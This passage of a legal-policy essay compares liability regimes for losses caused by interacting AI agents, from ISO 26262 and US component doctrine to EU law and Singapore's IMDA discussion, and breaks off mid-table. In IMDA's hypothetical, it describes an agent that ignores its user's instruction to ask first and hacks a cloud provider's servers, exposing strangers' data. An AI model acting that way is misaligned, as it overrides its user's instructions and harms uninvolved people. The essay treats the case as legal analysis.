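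ZVEI's example of a steering column lock shows how engineers pass an assumption about somebody else's component to the firm that can check it. The lock must engage only when the car is standing still, and its software gets the car's speed from another control unit over the vehicle's network. If it receives a speed of zero while the car is moving, the steering locks. The lock's engineers therefore make the software accept a zero only if the message has a valid sequence number and checksum. This catches a damaged or missing message, but not a wrong speed that the other unit sent intact. Nobody working on the lock alone could ensure that the speed signal meets ASIL D, the standard's strictest safety level, so the engineers also pass that requirement up to the engineers of the whole system.

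The buyer who integrates the part then has five steps to take, all of which ZVEI calls mandatory.

1. Derive safety requirements from the vehicle itself, and verify that the part's assumed requirements match them.
2. Ensure that the assumptions of use hold in the vehicle.
3. If either check fails, reject the part or add safety measures that make up for the mismatch.
4. Find another way to meet any safety requirement that the part cannot fulfil.
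5. Follow the safety manual, and justify any departure from it.

The integrator is also responsible for ensuring that the part and the rest of the software together do not violate the vehicle's safety goals. ZVEI warns that buyers considering an off-the-shelf part easily overlook the work all this takes. Suppliers have an obvious interest in this division of labour and write it into their own documents. Microchip states in its *Abbreviations and Definitions* that the system integrator must verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

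Off-the-shelf parts often include functions that a particular car doesn't need, and ISO 26262 allows these functions if the integrator can make sure they stay switched off. Switching off unneeded functions would also help with agents that are dangerous only in combination. If the retailer needs an agent only to buy stock, but it can also publish to the web, C should disable publishing before connecting it to an agent that reads customer records.

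Under ISO 26262, a supplier developing a part for a known customer makes a development interface agreement with that customer. The agreement states which firm will carry out each safety activity and what evidence they will exchange, but it does not by itself settle who pays after an accident. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), written when the standard was new, lists dividing safety activities between carmaker, supplier and chip maker as one of the standard's challenges.

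Under this procedure, developer A's manual for the retailer's purchase would list 24-hour quotes as an assumption of use, and C would check developer B's terms for a guarantee that covers it. If there were none, C could decline to connect the agents, persuade B to guarantee 24-hour quotes, or add a safety measure, such as a program between the agents that requests the price again before each resale.

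The comparison with cars has limits. A microcontroller usually stays as it was when the carmaker tested it, but developer B can change its sales agent overnight, so C's validation holds only until the next update. ZVEI also tells engineers not to assign software a probability of failure, and to treat a fault as either violating a safety requirement or not. That approach does not work for language models, so C would have to measure how often the combination fails and keep monitoring it after launch. This makes C's job more expensive than a carmaker's, but it doesn't make any other firm better placed to do it.

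### Component makers in American law

American product liability law has a similar starting point in the component parts doctrine, set out in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow. The maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product only if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the injured person must seek compensation from the firm that assembled the product. According to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*, a supplier must generally warn only about the risks of its own product, not those of the systems into which others integrate it.

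This doctrine favors developer B. Its sales agent did what B designed it to do, and if B's engineers didn't help connect it to the purchasing agent, neither situation applies. If they had helped C design the exchange of quotes, B would be more exposed to liability. The doctrine gives B a reason to keep its engineers away from C's project, even though C needs their help to find out how the sales agent behaves. The retailer could use the doctrine only as an analogy, because product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, and the retailer lost only money.

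A supplier cannot always leave the warning to whoever completes the product. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), five businesses had made pumps, blowers, turbines and other equipment for three Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work, but the businesses delivered much of it as "bare metal", and the Navy added the asbestos. Two veterans who had served on the ships developed cancer and later died, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn the men. The families apparently believed the Navy was immune from suit, and the makers of the asbestos products were bankrupt.

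Lower courts had disagreed about such cases. Some applied a foreseeability rule, under which a maker could be liable whenever it could foresee that somebody would use its product with a dangerous part. Others accepted the "bare-metal defence", under which a maker was not liable for a part that it had neither supplied nor installed, even if its product needed that part. By six votes to three, the Court chose a rule between them. A maker has a duty to warn when

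- its product requires the incorporation of a part,
- it knows, or should realise from the facts it has, that using the finished product as intended will probably put people in danger, and
- it has no reason to believe that the users will realise the danger.

The Court thought that a rule based on foreseeability alone would require makers to imagine every possible combination and would give users too many warnings. But a pump maker knows what the finished product will be, while an insulation maker may know only that its material could go into many different products. Makers must already warn about the dangers of their own products, so also warning about a required part adds little cost.

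This reasoning supports the integrator view, since it attaches the duty to whoever knows the finished product. The result supports it less, because the Navy did the integrating and the duty fell on the equipment makers. The Court noted that other courts had extended the rule to products that would be useless without the added part, and a purchasing agent is useless without a seller. By analogy with *DeVries*, if developer A knew that sellers often reprice within the day, and had no reason to think C would realise how badly A's agent copes with this, A should have warned C. It would be no defence that C had connected the agent to the seller. A court might not accept the analogy, however, because the U.S. Supreme Court confined its rule to maritime law, with its traditional concern for sailors, and declined to define the rule for other cases.

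### Article 25 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, such as one that sifts job applications. The provider is generally the firm that develops the system or has it developed. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the provider's duties before release, which include managing the risks, writing detailed technical documentation, declaring that the system conforms to the Act and registering it in an EU database.

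A firm can take on these duties without having developed anything. Under the current text of *Article 25*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An integrator that repurposes a general-purpose agent to screen CVs meets the last condition. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider.

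Amendments in July 2026 spelled out what this help includes. Where relevant, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. This comes close to requiring a safety manual, but it may not cover the assumption that caused the retailer's trouble. A developer can disclose only the limitations it knows about, and A may never have noticed that it was assuming 24 hours. The original provider also doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

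Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose model, tool, service or component goes into it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply fully with the Act. Suppliers that publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. The agreement serves some of the same functions as a development interface agreement, but its purpose is compliance with the Act rather than a sound interface between two agents.

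According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat AI systems as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This includes agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Under the draft, an integrator could not avoid the high-risk label by splitting a CV-screening tool into several agents that each look harmless.

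No firm has to comply with Article 25 yet. It belongs to Chapter III of the Act, whose rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Commission's AI Office still has to explain how the duties work in practice. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the office was developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain in June 2026.

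Even after 2027, Article 25 will not help the retailer, because buying stock from a wholesaler is not a high-risk use. The article also does not determine who compensates whom, which is covered by other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive. But like the car standard, it places the main burden on the firm that puts a system to its final purpose and requires the suppliers to help.

### When an agent chooses its own partners

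This view assumes that an integrator selected the parts. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post on the blog of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that agents increasingly do the selecting. A coordinating agent breaks a request into subtasks and passes them to specialist agents, often from other companies. If company X's agent hands work to company Y's, which calls company Z's, no human chose that combination. The component parts doctrine assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether X had "assembled" a product when X never specified the parts and its agent combined them during the task. The firm using the system may not know which agents worked for it. California's AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of the three companies should be held responsible.

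The retailer's case could also arise without C if the purchasing agent found sellers by itself. It could discover the wholesaler's sales agent in the morning, accept a quote, resell the units and place its order in the afternoon, and no person would have compared the two sets of terms.

The written agreements in Article 25(4) present the same problem. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes an agentic system that calls outside web services, such as search engines, while it runs. The provider can hardly sign an agreement with each service, and a service's operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system, since the connection exists only once the agent makes the call. Free web services are seldom exempt either, because few come with an open-source licence.

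The reply to Srinivasan is that somebody chose to deploy an agent that could pick its own partners. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which people grant to the agent. The firm that grants solution autonomy can attach conditions to it. It cannot check every pair of agents in advance, but it can check the rule its agent uses to pick partners. For example, the purchasing agent might resell before buying only when the seller's published terms hold a quote for 24 hours, and otherwise buy first.

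How far this reply holds depends on what the firm could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues point out that the law asks which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took, rather than holding them absolutely responsible for their agents or machines. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, take a stricter line from the common law of negligence. A defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that its deployer accepts. The stricter line is persuasive in the retailer's case, because anyone who lets an agent pick its own sellers can foresee that one of the sellers will change its prices, even without knowing which one or when.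 The reply is weaker when three unfamiliar agents together produce a kind of harm that nobody had seen before.

It also leaves open who the "somebody" is. Developer A wrote the rule by which the purchasing agent selects sellers, but the retailer switched the agent on and may have given it a list of approved sellers. Srinivasan mentions that the law could settle this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. She offers the presumption to legislators as one option, alongside joint and several liability and liability in proportion to fault, and doesn't say what would rebut it. In the example, the purchasing agent is the orchestrating agent, so A would pay unless it could prove, say, that B had broken a promise or that the retailer had overridden the selection rule.

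The presumption would spare the retailer from working out which agent in the chain went wrong. It would also give A a reason to keep good records, since A could not rebut it without them. Srinivasan separately wants regulators to require a log at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. Without such logs, A's records would show what the purchasing agent sent to the sales agent and what came back, but not which other agents the sales agent consulted. A might then pay for a fault two steps away because A could not prove where it occurred.

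Some would go further than a presumption. Blycha and colleagues call it "a live legal question" whether the person responsible for an orchestrating agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. They warn that firms would hold back from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure against that liability. This warning deserves a little less weight because they are promoting their own technical and legal system to fill that gap. A presumption would be milder, since a developer with good evidence could escape it. Its more likely drawback is that developers would restrict their agents to familiar partners, making it harder for a new wholesaler with an unknown sales agent to get its first order.

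### Layers the integrator cannot inspect

Even an integrator who chooses both agents may know little about the components inside them. Developer B's sales agent may use a language model from one company, run on another's servers and read stock levels from a third's database. Reed and colleagues find that the relevant knowledge is spread along such chains. The model's developer knows its limitations but not how others will use it. The firms that adapt the model know more about the setting but are often smaller and less technically capable. The final users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses found further up the chain. Since no single firm knows all of this, placing full responsibility on one makes it liable for things it doesn't know about or control.

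Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the final user, and they do not count equally against the integrator view. First, a supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons. An integrator with enough bargaining power can respond by insisting on a safety manual, but a small firm dealing with a large AI company lacks that power. Second, the supplier may not know about the risk, in which case holding the integrator liable will reveal nothing that holding the supplier liable would not. Third, the risk may come from the way the parts interact. This supports the integrator view, because the integrator is the first firm to have the parts together.

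Control is the harder problem. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that a firm can be coherently accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. C might learn of developer B's update immediately and still be unable to stop it. C can disconnect the agents or make the purchasing agent recheck its prices, which is enough control to limit the loss from a new pricing schedule. But C has too little control when the fault lies deep in a language model that half of its products depend on, because it can neither repair the model nor easily do without it.

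Schnurr proposes that each firm collect the missing information from its own suppliers and pass it to its customer, so that the provider deals only with firms it already has legal agreements with. C would ask B about the sales agent, and B would ask the database company. Schnurr observes that suppliers often know about coming updates that the provider has not heard of, while the provider knows how the parts interact. B could use such a chain to tell C about its switch to hourly repricing. To avoid overwhelming suppliers, he would limit requests to what the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act, and allow more requests for inputs that have more effect on the system's risks.

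But Schnurr would also limit the duty under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contractual relationship with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms unless they marketed the product for such uses. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, and companies that supply AI inputs would gain from the narrower duty. The restriction would be serious for an agent that finds its partners while it runs. The purchasing agent's deployer has no prior agreement with a wholesaler that the agent has just found, so under an equivalent rule for ordinary trade, the sales agent's developer would owe the deployer no information. Whoever answered for the combination would then be responsible for a part that its developer had told them nothing about.

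The objection from scattered knowledge therefore rules out making the integrator answer alone, but not making it answer first. Reed and colleagues take a position close to the second. They would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, and also hold developers, deployers and integrators responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

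### The four variants under this view

C's responsibility is clearest in variant 2, where developer A documented its need for 24-hour quotes and developer B never agreed to meet it. C could have read A's documentation, searched B's terms for a matching promise and found none. Under the car industry's procedure, C then had to reject the combination or add a safety measure, and it is responsible if it did neither.

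C does not necessarily owe the full $5,000, though. If C had added a recheck that caught the new price before the agent resold anything, the agent would have stopped, and the retailer would have made no profit and no loss. C's omission therefore cost the retailer $3,000. The remaining $2,000 is profit that depended on an $18 price nobody had promised to hold. C would owe that too only if it should have made the agent buy before reselling, a precaution that protects the margin but can leave the retailer with unsold stock.

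In variant 4, too, C bears the loss, which the first view left with the retailer, unless C took a reasonable precaution that failed. Developer B's promise was "subject to stock", and C could see those words. C had no part in emptying the warehouse, but it connected an agent that sells first and buys later to a seller that might run out.

In variant 3, C did find a matching promise, and developer B's update broke it. ZVEI allows a buyer to rely on a part's specified functions if the supplier's assumptions match the system, and under section 5 of the Restatement, a component maker answers for a component that is itself defective. B therefore answers for the full $5,000, because it had promised that the $18 price would last. C shares the responsibility only if it had undertaken to monitor B's quotes and failed to do so. Under a stricter version of the view, C would pay the retailer at once and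 then recover the money from B. The retailer would need to pursue only one firm, but C would carry the risk that B had gone bankrupt, as the asbestos makers in *DeVries* had.

Variant 1 is the most awkward case for this view, because nobody wrote the assumption down. C had no manual to check, and tests before the update would have shown quotes lasting as long as they always had. It is still reasonable to hold C responsible, because how long a price lasts is one of the first things to ask about when connecting a buyer to a seller, and C could have refused an agent that came with no list of assumptions. The same conclusion would be hard to defend for a subtler assumption in the purchasing agent's design. C would answer for something it could not have discovered, while developer A, the only firm in a position to discover it, would bear no responsibility. ISO 26262 guards against that result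 by requiring the supplier to communicate its assumptions, and an integrator rule for agents would need the same requirement.

The retailer is worst off under this view when there is no C. If the retailer connected the two agents itself, it is the integrator, and in variants 1, 2 and 4 it has nobody to claim from. The same is true if it switched on an agent that chooses its own sellers, unless legislators adopt the presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer. With that presumption, the retailer would start with a claim against A.

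## The view that the injured party may claim from any firm in the chain

Under the third view, the retailer can claim its whole loss from any firm in the chain, and the firms then divide the bill among themselves. Otherwise, if there is no integrator to claim from, the retailer must show whether developer A or developer B was at fault, using records that mostly belong to other firms.

The argument starts from how little a victim can find out. The retailer knows what it ordered, paid and lost, but not which services the sales agent consulted or whether somebody updated either agent that morning. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) discussed this problem between March and May 2026 with more than 20 members of the country's legal community, some of whom thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong inside an agent. An expert can examine ordinary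 code if the developer hands it over. But a trained model's behaviour also depends on its training data, and nobody can say how many examples are enough to train a model properly.

Investigation can also cost more than the loss. An expert who charges $250 an hour to read several firms' records would cost as much as the retailer's $5,000 loss after 20 hours. A sensible retailer would give up, and the developers would have lost nothing by letting their agents clash.

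The firms are better placed because they hold the logs, can agree in advance how to divide losses, and can spread an occasional loss over thousands of customers through prices or insurance. Having to pay first would also give them a reason to keep good records, as the presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer would.

### Fault, strict liability, and joint and several liability

Under fault-based liability, a firm pays only if it was careless. In the common-law tort of negligence, the retailer would have to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable firm, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Under strict liability, the retailer would not have to prove carelessness, but would still have to prove that something about the firm's product or activity, usually a defect, caused the loss. A developer that tested its agent as thoroughly as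 anyone could would therefore have a good answer to a negligence claim, but might still be strictly liable.

Under joint and several liability, when more than one firm is liable for the same loss, the victim may collect all of it from whichever firm it chooses, though only once. The firm that pays may then recover the others' shares from them. Legislators can combine this rule with fault-based or strict liability.

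Suppose a court attributes half of the retailer's $3,000 out-of-pocket loss to developer A, a third to developer B and a sixth to integrator C, and B has gone bankrupt. If each firm owed only its own share, the retailer would collect $1,500 from A and $500 from C, and would not recover the other $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the retailer can collect the full $3,000 from either A or C, and those two firms then have to cover B's $1,000 between them. If they split it in proportion to their own shares, A ends up paying $2,250 and C $750.

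### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with joint and several liability. It replaces a 1985 directive and requires member states to let an injured person claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. Software now counts as a product. The recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, include AI systems in this, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treat their developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

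Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it, such as products it connects to. This closes a gap in the first view, under which developer A could avoid blame by publishing an assumption that no counterpart had accepted. A court would now consider whether A could foresee that a seller's agent would break the assumption. It would also consider what A published, because a product's instructions are among the circumstances, but would not decide the case on that alone.

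Developer A also could not escape liability by pleading that it never noticed its own assumption. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, but its own ignorance is not enough. A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, and a firm keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If an update made developer B's sales agent defective, B would be as liable as if it had released the agent that way.

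When a defective component makes a whole product defective, the component's maker and the product's manufacturer are both liable, provided that the component became part of the product within the manufacturer's control. In one example from the recitals, a smart television is advertised with a video application that the buyer must download from another company. If the application is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the application's maker. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the whole product or in instructions from the product's manufacturer. This defence resembles the American component parts doctrine, except that the component maker bears the burden of proof.

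Agents that find their own partners fit these rules badly. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by failing to forbid it. Developer A did more than that by building an agent to seek out strangers' agents, but it never approved the wholesaler's sales agent in particular. If a court found no consent, the sales agent would not be a component of A's product. An injured person would then have to prove a defect in the sales agent, or in the purchasing agent for relying on it.

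Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any of them, and the firm that pays can seek repayment from the others under national law. No contract term can limit what a firm owes the injured person. Firms can still make terms with each other, and the directive specifically protects an agreement by a manufacturer not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses if that component proves defective.

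The directive also eases the problem of proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if

- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that damage, which can include a legal duty to keep logs, or
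- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants may rebut these presumptions.

These aids are for the person claiming compensation. A firm that has paid and wants to recover the money from another firm relies on national rules, which may or may not let it take over the victim's rights. Developer A could therefore be held liable to an injured customer because of a presumption, then have to prove developer B's fault without the help of a presumption.

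Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that firms place on the market or put into service from that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording in May from "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December 2026", so that the 9th is included. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if an update or the system's own learning changed it, so an agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules if it is modified later.

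In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted published drafts in about a third of the member states. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that by 17 August Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other states had published bills. It did not list the other 16 member states. The drafts differ on points that matter to developers. Finland's has no defence for undiscoverable defects. The German and Slovak drafts omit the rule on small software companies. The German government considers that rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows the agreements it covers.

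### Why the retailer cannot use it

The directive compensates only natural persons, so the retailer, as a company, cannot claim under it. It also covers only death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself, so even a self-employed shopkeeper who lost $3,000 on the same purchase would have no claim.

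A householder might be able to claim under the directive. Suppose her home-heating agent relies on an energy supplier's agent to announce interruptions, and an update stops the announcements. The heating fails while she is away, and the pipes freeze and burst. Because she is a natural person with damaged property, she could claim from the maker of whichever agent was defective, or from either maker if both were. The retailer would have to rely on other national law on contracts and negligence, which the directive leaves in place.

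### Singapore's hypothetical case

IMDA's group compared negligence and strict liability using an invented case. Alice uses a general-purpose assistant from Company Y, whose terms make users responsible for the agent's actions. She gives it access to a document that contains her card details and is stored by cloud provider Z, and tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. She then asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, as its service agreement allows, so the agent hacks into Z's servers. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice, but didn't because she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

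Z and the other victims would have difficulty at every stage of a negligence claim, starting with establishing a duty of care. The group mostly agreed that carelessness by any of the firms could foreseeably cause damage, but Company Y has no close relationship with Z or with strangers whose documents Z stores. A duty to all of them would be close to a duty to the whole world. However, companies intend such products for use at scale, and people already expect these companies to fix security flaws.

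To decide who had been careless, the group considered what each party controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could have disclosed its remaining weaknesses. Company Y could have tested the whole agent and given users a way to approve its actions. The firm whose tool operated the browser had a stronger defence, because the tool did exactly what the agent selected. The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a user must watch a general-purpose agent constantly. Z had taken industry-standard security measures, but the group left open whether firms like Z should also guard against agents specifically.

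Causation is also hard to prove. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it detected Alice's instruction and disregarded it, but such text does not reliably show how a model reached its decision. A court might also find that hacking was such an abnormal result of booking a class that no one could have foreseen it. The group accepted that the attack could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would recover nothing.

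Under the strict liability regime the group considered, the model developer, Company Y and any deployer could share liability from the outset. Z could claim from any of them without proving carelessness. The firms would then argue over each one's share, which would depend partly on how much control it had. Because that argument could take years, the law might name one firm to pay first, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the victim. The group thought it would be hard to decide which firms should share liability and which should pay first.

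Members disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. Supporters expected it to get victims compensated and make developers limit what their agents can do. Critics objected that it has traditionally covered dangerous activities or products with a clear scope, while the harm an agent causes can spread unpredictably. They also feared that users would grow careless, and that developers who had invested in safeguards would fare no better than those who had not. Other members replied that even a careful developer had released its agent knowing it was unpredictable.

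Members also disagreed about how unusual the problem of proof is. Some thought courts could adapt existing rules case by case, while others considered agents far harder to investigate than anything courts usually handle. A majority believed the common law could deal with many cases. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta took part in a personal capacity. Strict liability would bind those companies, which is a reason to treat the paper's caution with some care.

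### California's AB 316 and a bill in Congress

California's AB 316, which passed in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it does not settle which of these regimes applies. It covers any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy argument (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025), but Air Canada had tried a similar one. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

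Business groups feared that courts might read California's AB 316 as a ban on all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

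In the retailer's case, developer A could not blame its own agent, but it could blame developer B, and B could blame integrator C. The retailer would still have to prove every element of its claim. AB 316 therefore ensures that some person or firm can be held responsible for each agent, on which the third view depends, but it does not give the victim a right to recover its full loss from any one of them.

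A narrower proposal in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, addresses hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop such operators and developers.

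Hawley has argued that the law should treat agents as products, but "recklessly" and "reasonable" are terms from fault-based liability. In Singapore's example, Company Y could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not help the retailer, because nobody hacked anything.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced it, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still treats it as pending. President Trump has repeatedly opposed further AI regulation, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party over the issue.

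### How much the objections weigh

The fear of unlimited liability is well founded if "any firm in the chain" means every firm whose software took part. The company behind the wholesaler's stock database might charge one cent per query. If the retailer could collect its $3,000 from that company, the company would lose the income from 300,000 queries over a purchase it knew nothing about. The directive avoids this by making a firm liable only if its own product was defective or it built someone else's defective component into its product. Only those firms are jointly liable.

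IMDA's group suggested further limits, such as a cap on the amount, a maximum number of steps between the firm and the victim, or a restriction to high-risk uses or sales to consumers. Each has a drawback; a restriction to consumers, for example, would exclude the retailer again. The European Union rejected financial ceilings in its directive because they would weaken the protection of natural persons. That reason is weaker for lost trading profits, so a cap would be easier to justify in the retailer's case.

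The directive lets courts reduce a victim's compensation for the victim's own fault, which somewhat limits moral hazard among users. Developers also still have a reason to be careful if the loss is finally divided according to fault, because careful developers can recover what they paid from careless ones. But to recover from developer B, developer A must prove what B had promised and what B's agent did, which requires the interface contracts of the first view and logs that both firms trust. If neither exists, the loss stays with whichever firm the victim chose to claim from.

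Joint liability will often make large firms pay for small ones, because victims have good reason to pursue rich companies. But a small integrator in the retailer's own city may be easier to sue than a foreign AI company, and it may already have given up its right to recover the money from other firms in the chain. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The directive's protection for small software companies does not help a small integrator, since it shields component makers from repayment claims, and only if the manufacturer agrees. Legislators who adopt this view would need to stop large suppliers from contracting out of repayment, or the cost of compensating the victim would often stay with a firm that had little to do with the fault.

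The objections are therefore stronger against some victims' claims than others. Someone whose documents leaked because a stranger's agent hacked Z chose none of these firms and could not have negotiated with them. The retailer chose its agent and could have asked for a guarantee or bought insurance, so the case for making other firms pay first is weaker, though proof is just as difficult.

### The four variants under this view

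Suppose a legislature extended the directive's rules to businesses' financial losses, so that an agent could be defective because it exposed its user to a foreseeable loss. C, which connected the agents, would count as the manufacturer of the combined system.

| Variant | Amount | The retailer can claim from | Who should bear it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody stated the 24 hours | $3,000 | A or C | Mostly A |
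| 2. A stated it, B never accepted it | $3,000 | C, and A unless it proves its defence | C |
| 3. B promised it and broke the promise | $5,000 | B or C | B |
| 4. B's promise lapsed when stock ran out | $3,000 | A or C | A and C, in disputed shares |

In variant 1, developer A's agent is defective because any developer could foresee that a seller might change its prices within a day. A should bear most of the loss, and C should bear a smaller part because it did not ask how long a quote lasted. Developer B sold at its current price and had promised nothing, so its agent was not defective. Under the widest version of this view, the retailer could still claim from B, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower version.

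Variant 2 shifts the loss to C, which joined the agents without meeting A's documented condition. A can argue, under the component maker's defence, that the fault lay in C's design. If the court rejects that defence, A pays the retailer and tries to recover the money from C.

In variant 3, the retailer can claim the full $5,000, including lost profit, from either B or C. C is liable for a defective component even if it checked B's terms carefully. If the retailer claimed from C, C would then recover the money from B unless B was bankrupt, as under the stricter version of the integrator view.

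This view differs most from the earlier ones in Variant 4. The first left the loss with the retailer, and the second excused C if it had taken a reasonable precaution that failed. Under this view, a court could call the combined system defective, no matter how careful C had been, because it sold goods before buying them from a seller that might run out. The firms whose orders emptied the warehouse owe nothing because they supplied no part of the system. But if neither A nor C was careless, fault can't determine their shares, and they would need a fallback, such as equal halves or a split agreed beforehand.

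If the retailer connected the agents itself, it can still claim from developer A in variants 1 and 4, where the integrator view left it with nobody to claim from. A court might reduce the sum, because the retailer could also have asked how long quotes lasted or whether stock might run out. In variant 2, the retailer would probably recover little, because A's documentation had warned it.

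## The view that the platform operator should set and enforce the rules

Joint liability can get a victim paid, but the firm that pays first needs agreed terms and trusted logs to recover the money from the others. Agents with no prior dealings that trade for a single purchase usually have neither. Under the fourth view, the platform operator should provide both and require agents to accept them before they can trade there. If the retailer and the wholesaler traded through a marketplace, its operator could require an expiry time on every quote, keep a copy of each one, and settle disputes from its own records.

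One argument for this view is that it requires fewer agreements. If 500 buyers each wanted terms with all 200 sellers, they would need 100,000 agreements (500 × 200). If every buyer and seller signed with the operator instead, they would need only 700. A new wholesaler could also deal with all 500 buyers on its first day, whereas a presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer would push buyers towards sellers they already know.

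An operator can also suspend an agent or keep a deposit within minutes, which no court can do, and it can see every member at once. Reid and colleagues describe sellers whose pricing agents never exchange a message but each learn that rivals match price cuts and follow price rises, so prices drift upwards. A seller might find the explanation in its own agent's recorded reasoning, but it profits from the higher prices and has little reason to look. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but an operator could look for the same pattern among agents by comparing all their prices.

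### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the least common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

| Tier | What binds the agents | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
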